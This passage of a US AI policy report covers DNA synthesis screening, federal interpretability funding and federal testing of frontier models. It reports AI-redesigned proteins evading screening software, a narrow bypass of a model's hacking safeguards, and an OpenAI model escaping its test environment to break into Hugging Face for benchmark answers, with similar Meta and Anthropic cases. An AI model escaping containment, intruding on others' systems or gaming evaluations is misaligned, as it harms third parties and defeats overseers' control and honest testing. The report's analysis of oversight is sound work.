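Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a bill in January 2026 that would deal with both. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would direct the commerce secretary to write binding rules. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, sellers would have to screen orders, verify customers' identities and support a privacy-preserving way to detect split orders. They would also face audits, and fines could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company.

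A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Neither bill appears to have left committee, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI is already asking for a merged bill early in the next Congress. It would cover every supplier, reseller and machine maker, whether or not the buyer has federal funding, and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules.

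California has had a law on gene synthesis and the state's public universities since 2022, and legislators in California and New York have proposed broader requirements.

### Can the software keep up with AI?

Screening software recognises a dangerous sequence by its resemblance to one in its database. AI tools for protein design may weaken this method, since they can propose proteins with a familiar shape but an unfamiliar sequence.

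In October 2025, *Science* published a test of this weakness by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues. They used AI design tools to rework known proteins of concern and ran the results through four screening programs. They did not make the proteins, but judged whether each might still function from its computer-predicted shape. Redesigned versions could get past the software. Updates to the programs reduced the weakness but did not remove it (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*).

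In a 2026 follow-up, they tested whether the updated programs would still recognise the redesigned proteins if a customer ordered the DNA in fragments. The team cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins into about 700,000 pieces, and did the same with 1,036 harmless ones to count false alarms. Two of the four programs performed well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the new federal minimum. Of the other two, one missed too much and the other flagged too many harmless pieces, but both improved after upgrades.

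The researchers scored each program on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means every label is right and 0 is no better than guessing. At 50 nucleotides the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a seller's choice of software makes a large difference. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a program scores 0.8 if it labels nine in ten of each kind correctly, and 0.5 if it labels three in four of each kind correctly.

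These results favor the software somewhat more than they appear to, because the follow-up used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four programs had already caught when whole. It did not test the ones that escaped in the first study. Several authors work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. Outside checking is also slower because the detailed data, which could help an attacker, are available only on request.

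A separate experiment with harmless proteins suggested that the AI tools it tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and differs enough to evade the updated software. Wittmann and colleagues find this reassuring only about today's tools. They expect the current screening method to fail if design tools improve enough. Programs that would judge a sequence by its function are not ready for use. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* criticises the Cotton–Klobuchar bill for not dealing with redesigned sequences, and NTI wants NIST to test screening software against such sequences.

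Screening lets officials guard against AI-assisted attacks without restricting AI. But if design tools can produce dangerous sequences that screening misses, officials will have to consider restricting the tools themselves.

### Why it is easy to support

Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three from 2006 to 2018. The count is generous, since it includes letters, strategies and unpassed bills, and none of the 18 is a statute. But it shows steady interest from both parties and under both presidents.

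Screening has kept support partly because the danger is familiar. Governments worried about biological weapons long before chatbots existed, and the coronavirus pandemic showed how much harm a new virus can do. The discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, also linked the subject to China. A senator can support screening without having a view on superintelligence. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) lists the aims as keeping American biotechnology from "bad actors" and securing American leadership in biosecurity.

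The cost also falls on a small industry, much of which wants the rule. Companies that already screen have to compete with others that save money by not screening, a complaint the November policy acknowledges in its preamble. A law covering everyone would end that advantage. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes the conservative argument that screening would help American industry win, because companies that refuse to comply would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. Nearly all the firms that provide screening as a service are American, so stricter rules could also create an export business.

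Finally, AI companies can easily support screening because it doesn't require them to delay a model. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA makers in signing an open letter that called for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They warned that the "knowledge barriers" that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons may erode, in a passage that the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted to OSTP three weeks later. The AI executives were asking Congress to regulate another industry to reduce a danger from their own products. They have a good argument for this, since a check on DNA orders works whether an attacker used an American AI model, a foreign one or none.

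These reasons explain why screening has survived, but not why a measure with so little opposition arrived fifteen months late. Cuts to staff and budgets partly explain the delay. Mehta and Hopkins blame them for stalling biosecurity work at the health department, and by August 2026 the administration was rebuilding what it had cut because it feared AI-enabled attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The measure probably also had few people regularly pressing for it. A university that has to replace its DNA supplier probably won't call the White House about a missed deadline, as an AI company that wants a data centre permit would.

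The cost also spreads further than the political argument suggests, because the industry may be willing to pay for screening but somebody else has to pay for checking that it happens. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money will come in time for everything the agency has to do. Esvelt expects a heavy workload for university biosafety officers.

### Cost, foreign sellers and machines on the bench

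At seven to nine cents per base pair, a gene of 1,000 base pairs sells for $70 to $90. An hour of a trained biologist's time on a flagged order could cost that much. Big companies can spread this cost over many orders, so a strict rule may favour them over small ones, a risk that Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* offers one answer, an automated system that is free for sellers and keeps orders private, although people would still have to investigate flagged orders.

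Foreign sellers are harder to regulate. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found that more than 700 companies worldwide are known to provide synthetic DNA, and that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the November policy takes effect only inside the United States.

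US buyers account for 30% to 40% of purchases, which gives Washington some influence abroad. Mehta and Hopkins think rules for this market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign sellers would have to comply to keep their American customers. That estimate fits a law covering all buyers better than it fits the present policy. Some large Chinese sellers, including BGI, already follow the industry consortium's standards. The European Union is considering a mandate with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. A company with sales of $400 million could be fined up to $20 million, far above the maximum in the Cotton–Klobuchar bill. Britain has only voluntary guidance.

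Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, bypassing mail-order sellers. The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall points out that many older machines are already in use, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. She adds that scientists can alter a germ's DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help against any outbreak.

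The most serious gap may be the lack of coverage for US buyers without federal funding. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, but that figure understates the problem because an attacker wouldn't need a grant. Sellers that serve customers with and without federal funding may screen everyone, which the policy encourages but doesn't require. Monrad and colleagues (2026), writing for the funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030.

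Screening reaches the fourth step of the yardstick, a binding rule, but the rule applies only to buyers with federal money and does not take full effect until October 2027. Screening is weaker on the second step because NIST may not get the funds to do its part. The policy is too new for there to be evidence that it has stopped a dangerous order. The companies that build AI models could endorse it because it was never meant to delay a model.

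## Has Washington paid for the interpretability research it promised?

The Action Plan called for research into how AI models work, because even their developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. The government has since set up a programme for this research, but it had no projects under way by late August 2026. The White House had also asked Congress to cut funding for AI research in fiscal 2026.

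### What the researchers are trying to do

Suppose an intelligence agency uses an AI model to search satellite photographs, and the model reports a missile launcher in one of them.

An interpretability researcher would want to know why the model identified the launcher. It may have recognised the launcher's shape, or reacted to the dirt track beside it because most launchers in its training pictures stood next to one. Control research tries to make a system do what its operators intend, for example by having the model call a human analyst when it is unsure, or by letting operators interrupt it mid-task. Robustness research deals with enemies who try to fool the model, perhaps by painting a pattern on the launcher's roof or slipping doctored photographs into the training data.

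Ordinary testing finds some of the same problems. Tests alone could reveal that the targeting software in the earlier example made most of its mistakes at dusk. But if researchers found that the software was relying on shadows, the commander would also know to distrust it in fog, even if nobody had tested it there.

A model's behavior is hard to explain because its internal work consists of very long lists of numbers. Anthropic recently announced a method for translating those numbers into ordinary text. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) cite this method as an example of progress. They think such translations could help show when and why a model might behave dangerously or deceptively, though the method takes vast amounts of computing power.

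A translation can also be wrong. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky long-term research for the Pentagon, warns that automated explanations may read well without accurately describing what the model did, leading people to trust it too much (*AI Forge*, 2026). Researchers therefore need to test explanations by experiment. If an explanation mentions a dirt track, they can edit the track out of the photograph and see whether the model still reports a launcher.

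### What happened to the three promises

The Action Plan gives a military reason for funding interpretability research. In a passage that Breaking Defense quoted, it says a "lack of predictability" makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends a DARPA research programme, a place for interpretability in the next national AI research plan, and "AI hackathons" at which outside experts would test AI systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* described this as a call for "major investment".

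The DARPA programme exists and is called AI Forge. DARPA runs it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies met to agree on the research problems. DARPA published a list of fifteen problems in June.

Many of them would also interest someone who fears losing control of AI. One is to build a sealed environment for AI agents that assumes the agents may be untrustworthy. Another is to design tests that a model cannot game by recognising that it is being tested. DARPA also wants to lay the groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about extreme risks from AI, welcomed the programme as a way to get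 alignment research into military use.

The sums are small. In June DARPA expected to fund several university projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more (DARPA, *AI Forge Program*, 2026). The first-round limit was $1.5 million per project, with computing power paid for separately (GovSignals, *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's site). If "several" means six, a year of projects at that limit would cost $9 million.

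In late August the site listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards since then. A year-long project that starts after August 2026 could report early findings but would normally finish more than two years after the Action Plan came out.

Progress on the national research plan is harder to see. Officials collected public comments on it in April and May 2025, before the Action Plan existed. The research plan was to map out federal research for the next three to five years, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), a June web page from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The White House does not appear to have published the research plan by early December 2026.

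No agency appears to have held the promised hackathons either. The closest substitute is an evaluation platform that the standards agency NIST launched in July 2026. It grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST provides (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). That may produce fairer scores than a hackathon, where outside experts could nonetheless look for faults that NIST had not thought to test. Federal testing of finished models has grown faster, mainly because of cyber risks.

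This fits a wider pattern. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations in late August. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly carried out, nine as in progress and 33 as unverifiable from public information. Agencies had done best where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and worse where they needed money from Congress. By then, AI Forge had produced a report, a request for information and a list of universities.

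### What the White House asked Congress for

NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives the official budget figures for AI research, in millions of dollars:

| | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | Change, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 | −22% |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 | −25% |
| NSF | 550 | 549 | 412 | −25% |
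| NIST, which houses CAISI | 42 | 47 | 48 | +1% |

The 2025 total includes about $105 million in supplemental money. Excluding that money, the proposed cut for all agencies is 19%. The two agencies that developed AI Forge would each have lost a quarter of their AI research money.

The White House sent this request to Congress in May 2025, two months before the Action Plan, so the cuts were not a decision to ignore the plan. But in May 2026 the administration was still presenting the request as support for the plan's priorities. The administration also wasn't short of money for DARPA, since the same request would have raised the agency's electronics research funding from $731 million to $1,001 million.

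These figures are requests, and Congress can approve more or less. They also have no separate line for interpretability, which NITRD groups with other work on making AI systems secure, so they don't show how much the government spends on understanding models. At $9 million a year, AI Forge's projects would take less than 4% of the AI money requested for DARPA.

Fiscal 2027 was the first budget that the White House prepared after the Action Plan. *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (Axios, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the White House budget and science directors told agencies to put AI at the top of their research priorities for fiscal 2027. Yet the 2027 request would cut NSF's whole budget by 54.5%, to $4 billion, according to Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants. Those figures imply that NSF now has about $8.8 billion, so Congress seems to have refused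 most of the deep cuts that the administration sought for 2026, which included a 57% cut to NSF's computing research.

Money for using AI is growing much faster. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found significant growth in federal AI contracts. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure programme, which had received nothing in the previous two years (Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*). The request is more than 460 times the $9 million estimate for AI Forge, but all of it depends on Congress passing a separate budget bill.

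### Do the figures for underinvestment hold up?

Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the government spends too little. They cite a CNAS figure that the private sector invests roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power, data and models. The resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported more than 800 projects, according to NSF. In September 2026, NSF opened an operations centre to help make it permanent (Government Executive, 2026).

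NSF planned to spend $35 million on the centre over five years, or $7 million a year, according to Granted AI's *$195 Billion in One Month*. US private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024 (CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*), or about $15,600 for each dollar of NSF's planned annual spending on the centre. For that ratio to reach $23,000, private investment would have to be $161 billion, which is plausible for a later year. The $23,000 figure therefore seems about the right size, if the centre's grant is a fair measure of the resource's budget.

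The ratio is a poor measure of how neglected safety research is, though. Most private investment goes to building and selling AI rather than finding out how it works, and the ratio leaves out the computing power that companies donate to the resource. The resource also supports many kinds of research, including a University of Louisiana at Lafayette team's study of security problems in AI coding assistants.

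Non-defence AI research got roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS, about a fifth of the $16 billion that a national commission recommended for that year. The other figure, that this research gets about a tenth of what the commission recommended, compares 2025 spending with the $32 billion target for fiscal 2026.

The gap is larger when both figures are for 2026. The White House requested $2.8 billion for AI research that year, including defence. That is less than 9% of the target, even though the target excluded defence. But the commission wanted funding to double every year, and missing such a steep target doesn't show how much money researchers could have used well.

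### Does dominance require understanding?

Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that understanding AI would help the United States win the competition over it. Companies and military units will hesitate to adopt the most powerful models until they trust them, and developers cannot safely release a model that helps people build biological weapons unless its safeguards work. The country that knows most about its models' abilities and faults can therefore use them more widely. They argue that the government should pay for some of this knowledge because markets alone will not produce it.

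Computer chips offer a precedent, since Congress put nearly $1 billion into a joint research project with industry when American chip makers fell behind Japan's. Frazier and Rozenshtein want Congress to give the research resource a permanent legal basis and more money, and to increase NIST's funding. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) had a draft bill that would define the resource in law.

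CNAS's *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), published the day Trump took office, made a related argument by comparing AI with nuclear power. Accidents in the 1970s and 1980s eroded public confidence in reactors, and serious failures could likewise keep people from using AI. On this view, an accident could shrink the United States' lead more than the research would.

Critics can reply that AI companies already do most of this work. Anthropic developed the translation method without AI Forge, and OpenAI studies how to keep its agents doing what users want. Universities, by contrast, depend on others for frontier models and the computing power to study them.

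But companies have reasons to do too little. Competitors can benefit from a published safety finding without paying for it, and computing power used to study a model can't be used to run it for customers. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that critics have faulted OpenAI for giving such research very little of its computing power. A military buyer may also want a second opinion from someone who isn't selling the model. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the DARPA programme in 2025 but asked for work that industry neglects, such as studying how several AI systems interact, a problem now on DARPA's list.

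The national-security framing also affects who can do the research. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part. Yet DARPA wants the results released under open-source licences, which would let Chinese companies use them too. That is good for safety, since a Chinese model is less likely to cause an accident if its makers understand it, but it fits poorly with an argument about dominance unless American companies and agencies apply the results faster.

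A more basic objection is that understanding AI better may speed it up, which is the programme's stated purpose. DARPA's *AI Forge* page states the hypothesis that the research "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations". One of the fifteen problems concerns systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them false data. DARPA has already decided that the military benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, so it is asking researchers to make them safer rather than to consider whether to build them.

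Still, interpretability researchers could find that a model hides its aims or fails in ways nobody can predict, which would give opponents of a deployment much better evidence. Frazier and Rozenshtein also propose something closer to restraint: the president would use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over industry for national defence, to help AI companies agree on when not to deploy models with certain abilities. Under the act, companies that joined the agreement would have a defence against antitrust claims. But neither the agreement nor the interpretability research depends on the other.

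The results may also come too late. DARPA acknowledges that interpretability methods do not yet scale to larger models and wider use, and it plans to revise its list of problems every six months because the field changes quickly. A project could spend a year explaining a model that its maker has already replaced. Methods that work on several generations of models would avoid this problem, which is a reason to fund them instead of studies of one product.

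The argument for understanding AI has clearly reached the first step of the yardstick, inclusion in a policy text. It has only partly reached the second, funding, because AI Forge has a budget limit for each project but no publicly known recipient. Its researchers will show their results to the council that chooses the projects, but the programme does not require the Pentagon or AI companies to hold back models they cannot explain.

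## How did cyber danger bring federal testing of frontier models?

The clearest case of the US government holding back an AI model came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models because officials feared they could help hackers. Anthropic withdrew the models from all its customers for nearly three weeks. Only ten days before the restrictions, Trump had signed an order that ruled out mandatory licences for new models, and a year before that the department had removed "safety" from the name of its testing office.

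### From "safety" to "demonstrable risks"

The office began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

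Most of the testing continued. CAISI stayed inside the standards agency NIST, and its staff could still make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for abilities that might threaten national security. They were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also wanted them to look for backdoors in adversaries' models and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

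The change was mainly in which risks the office was meant to address. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competition. The word "demonstrable" matters because a tester can show in an afternoon whether a model can break into a practice network, but showing that some later model would escape its makers' control is much harder.

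CAISI kept the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had made in August 2024 but renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The original agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public disclosure of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

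On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. Developers may give the testers versions with weakened safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A model with safeguards will usually refuse to write an attack, so testing that version mostly measures how well it refuses. Officials also need to know what a spy could do after stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and removing the safeguards.

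None of this gives CAISI power over a release. If its testers found that a model could break into a bank's network, they could warn the company and other agencies, but the company could still release the model the next day.

### What the models could do

By May 2026 the danger was easy to demonstrate. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions published ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks built from real flaws in popular software, including the core of the Linux operating system. Each task gives an AI agent a reported flaw and asks it to produce a working attack. The software developer Simon Willison reports the main results in his blog post *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026).

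| Model | Successes out of 898 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 157 | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 120 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 54 | 6% |
| Each of the others tested | Fewer than 15 | Under 2% |

The best model completed only one task in six, but even that rate is alarming because an attacker needs only one way in and can set the model to work on hundreds of flaws at once. However, the researchers supplied the flaws and ran the tests under controlled conditions, whereas a real company may have staff who notice an intruder.

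Two other results in the table would have interested officials. OpenAI's score more than doubled from one version to the next, so a model that seemed harmless in one test could have a dangerous successor within months. The ability was concentrated in a few models from two companies, so the government could address most of the immediate danger by dealing with a handful of people.

### A review that companies may refuse

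The White House had already drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days to examine the most capable models before release. Politico published the draft on 22 May. Trump was due to sign it in late May but put it off after objections from the industry and from Sacks, according to a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The version he signed on 2 June allows 30 days.

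Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The benchmark is classified. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

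Suppose a company plans to let some banks and power companies use a new model from 1 April. Under the order, it could give government testers access from 2 March. If the company had already planned to spend March on its own tests, the review would cause no delay. Otherwise, it would delay the release by about a month. The banks and power companies could then use the model to find and repair flaws in their software before criminals gained access to the model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury Department, where companies and agencies can check reports of flaws and distribute the repairs.

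A developer can refuse all of this. The order's section on model review expressly gives agencies no authority to require a licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service lists other weaknesses: officials might set the threshold too narrowly, 30 days might be too short to find a danger, and a government store of details about models and software flaws could attract hackers. The order also relies on existing money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

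The order does not mention CAISI. The NSA decides which models qualify, and the commerce secretary has a consulting role through the director of NIST. Choosing the NSA is sensible if the worry is foreign hackers, since it knows most about them. But CAISI conducts unclassified tests, and a classified benchmark makes it harder for outside researchers to check whether the government has set the right threshold.

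### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly before any of the order's measures were in place. Only Fable was on general sale, and it had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that a US company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. The concern was that users could reach the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding flaws that a program's makers did not know about and writing code to attack them.

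At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Americans could legally keep using both models, but the company could not separate them from foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

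| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the restriction | Anthropic prepares to restore access |
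| 1 July | Anthropic starts restoring access | Customers again |

Anthropic described the bypass as narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The bypass consisted mainly of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen the model find a few minor, already known flaws this way, and it argued that other models on sale, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. It added that perfect safeguards are probably impossible for now, so if the government withdrew every model with a narrow weakness, no company could release a model.

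The restriction lasted 18 days. Commerce lifted it after reviewing the national-security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic announced that it would start restoring access the next day (The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the restriction and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

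### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence agencies of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

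Both provisions concern exports, and a foreigner who types a question into Fable probably hasn't received one. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a conversation with a model probably doesn't qualify, because the user sees the answers but not the weights or source code. The department had long treated the use of software over the internet as a service outside its export rules.

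The government's best reply relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A Chinese laboratory that could ask Fable millions of questions might use the answers to reproduce some of Fable's abilities. But engineers can similarly work backwards from a finished program to its source code, though slowly and imperfectly, and the regulations still do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

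Another mismatch is that the regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, while the restriction applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown also notes that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the restriction ended.

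In May 2025, the Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era rule that put model weights under export control, because it considered the rule a burden on innovation. Partly as a result, officials had to improvise when they wanted to restrict a model a year later.

### An attack nobody ordered

Two weeks after customers got Fable back, an AI system did break into a company, though no foreign government was behind it. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an unidentified AI agent had got into some of its systems. Five days later OpenAI admitted the agent was its own.

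OpenAI had been testing how well unreleased models could hack with their safeguards off. A model escaped its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, which was apparently ExploitGym. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face repaired the weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or data. OpenAI tightened its test environment and expected this to slow its research (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*).

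Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the incident as an example when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

The incident doesn't fit the usual argument about enemies. OpenAI had not released the model, nobody had stolen it, and the person who set the test presumably wanted an honest score. A review under the June order might have come too late, since it begins at most 30 days before a model goes to outside partners and the break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing. By the end of September, Meta had also disclosed a similar incident, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other people's systems from test environments without authorisation.

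### The Accord's four layers

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company appears as xAI in some accounts and SpaceX in others. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among them.

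The text asks each company for four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** Staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that get into computer systems in ways nobody intended.
2. **An internal team.** Other employees check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
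3. **An external auditor.** An independent firm or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer goes further than anything in the June order because it covers training as well as release and addresses models that misbehave without an enemy's help. Fifteen months after Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks, loss of control had become one of those risks, at least for computer systems.

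Clayton's task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber danger, biological danger, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

The Accord came without dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House published some.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
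|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The companies should find these deadlines easy to meet. They can hire an auditor in December without giving it much to do, because the minimum standards aren't due until a month later. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting date.

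### Can anyone enforce it?

Suppose an auditor discovers in March 2027 that a company's test environment has a flaw that lets its agents reach the internet. The auditor tells the board committee, which is supposed to get it fixed. But a competitor is about to release a new model, so the committee decides to let the tests run for another month before fixing the flaw. The company has then broken its promise without breaking any law, and the public might never hear about it.

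*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei called the Accord "a start". The signers acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Existing law gives the government some indirect ways to act. It could use the securities law that Kupor relies on, or consumer protection law, which lets the Federal Trade Commission act against businesses that deceive their customers. A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring its auditor might therefore face a case, but one that openly left the Accord would be at much less risk.

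The government's strongest threat may be the one it used in June, when Anthropic lost two products on a Friday evening. Every signer had seen that happen. On 26 June, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called the arrangement short-term and expected to offer the models more widely within weeks. The developer was free to refuse, but a company in its position would have had to wonder whether refusing would bring a letter from Lutnick.

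That kind of pressure can work, but it is a poor way to enforce a safety standard. A company can't predict what would prompt a letter, and officials can overlook a dangerous model if they like its maker.

Several proposals would strengthen federal testing. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers consider requiring tests of some models before release, and some bills would do so. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a blueprint OpenAI published in June would strengthen CAISI, but it would also write parts of several state AI laws into federal law and bar states from passing their own.

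### Why officials listened

Officials who had dismissed other warnings about AI took the one about cyberattacks seriously because they could see the danger for themselves. A sceptic can watch whether a model breaks into a test machine, but nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon.

The danger was also immediate. The flaws in ExploitGym came from software in real use, and models that could exploit them already existed. Even someone who expected powerful AI to be decades away could still want the local power company to fix its computers within months.

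A foreign government would also want the ability to attack networks with AI. This made caution compatible with dominance, because the United States would be worse off if China obtained a model that could attack American networks. The June order presents its measures as a way to strengthen both cybersecurity and "global AI dominance".

A short delay also helps more with hacking than with most other dangers. If banks and hospitals get a model a month before everyone else, they can repair their software in that time, and each repair makes the later release safer. A month's delay helps much less with a model that teaches people to make poisons, because nobody can make the human body resistant to them that quickly.

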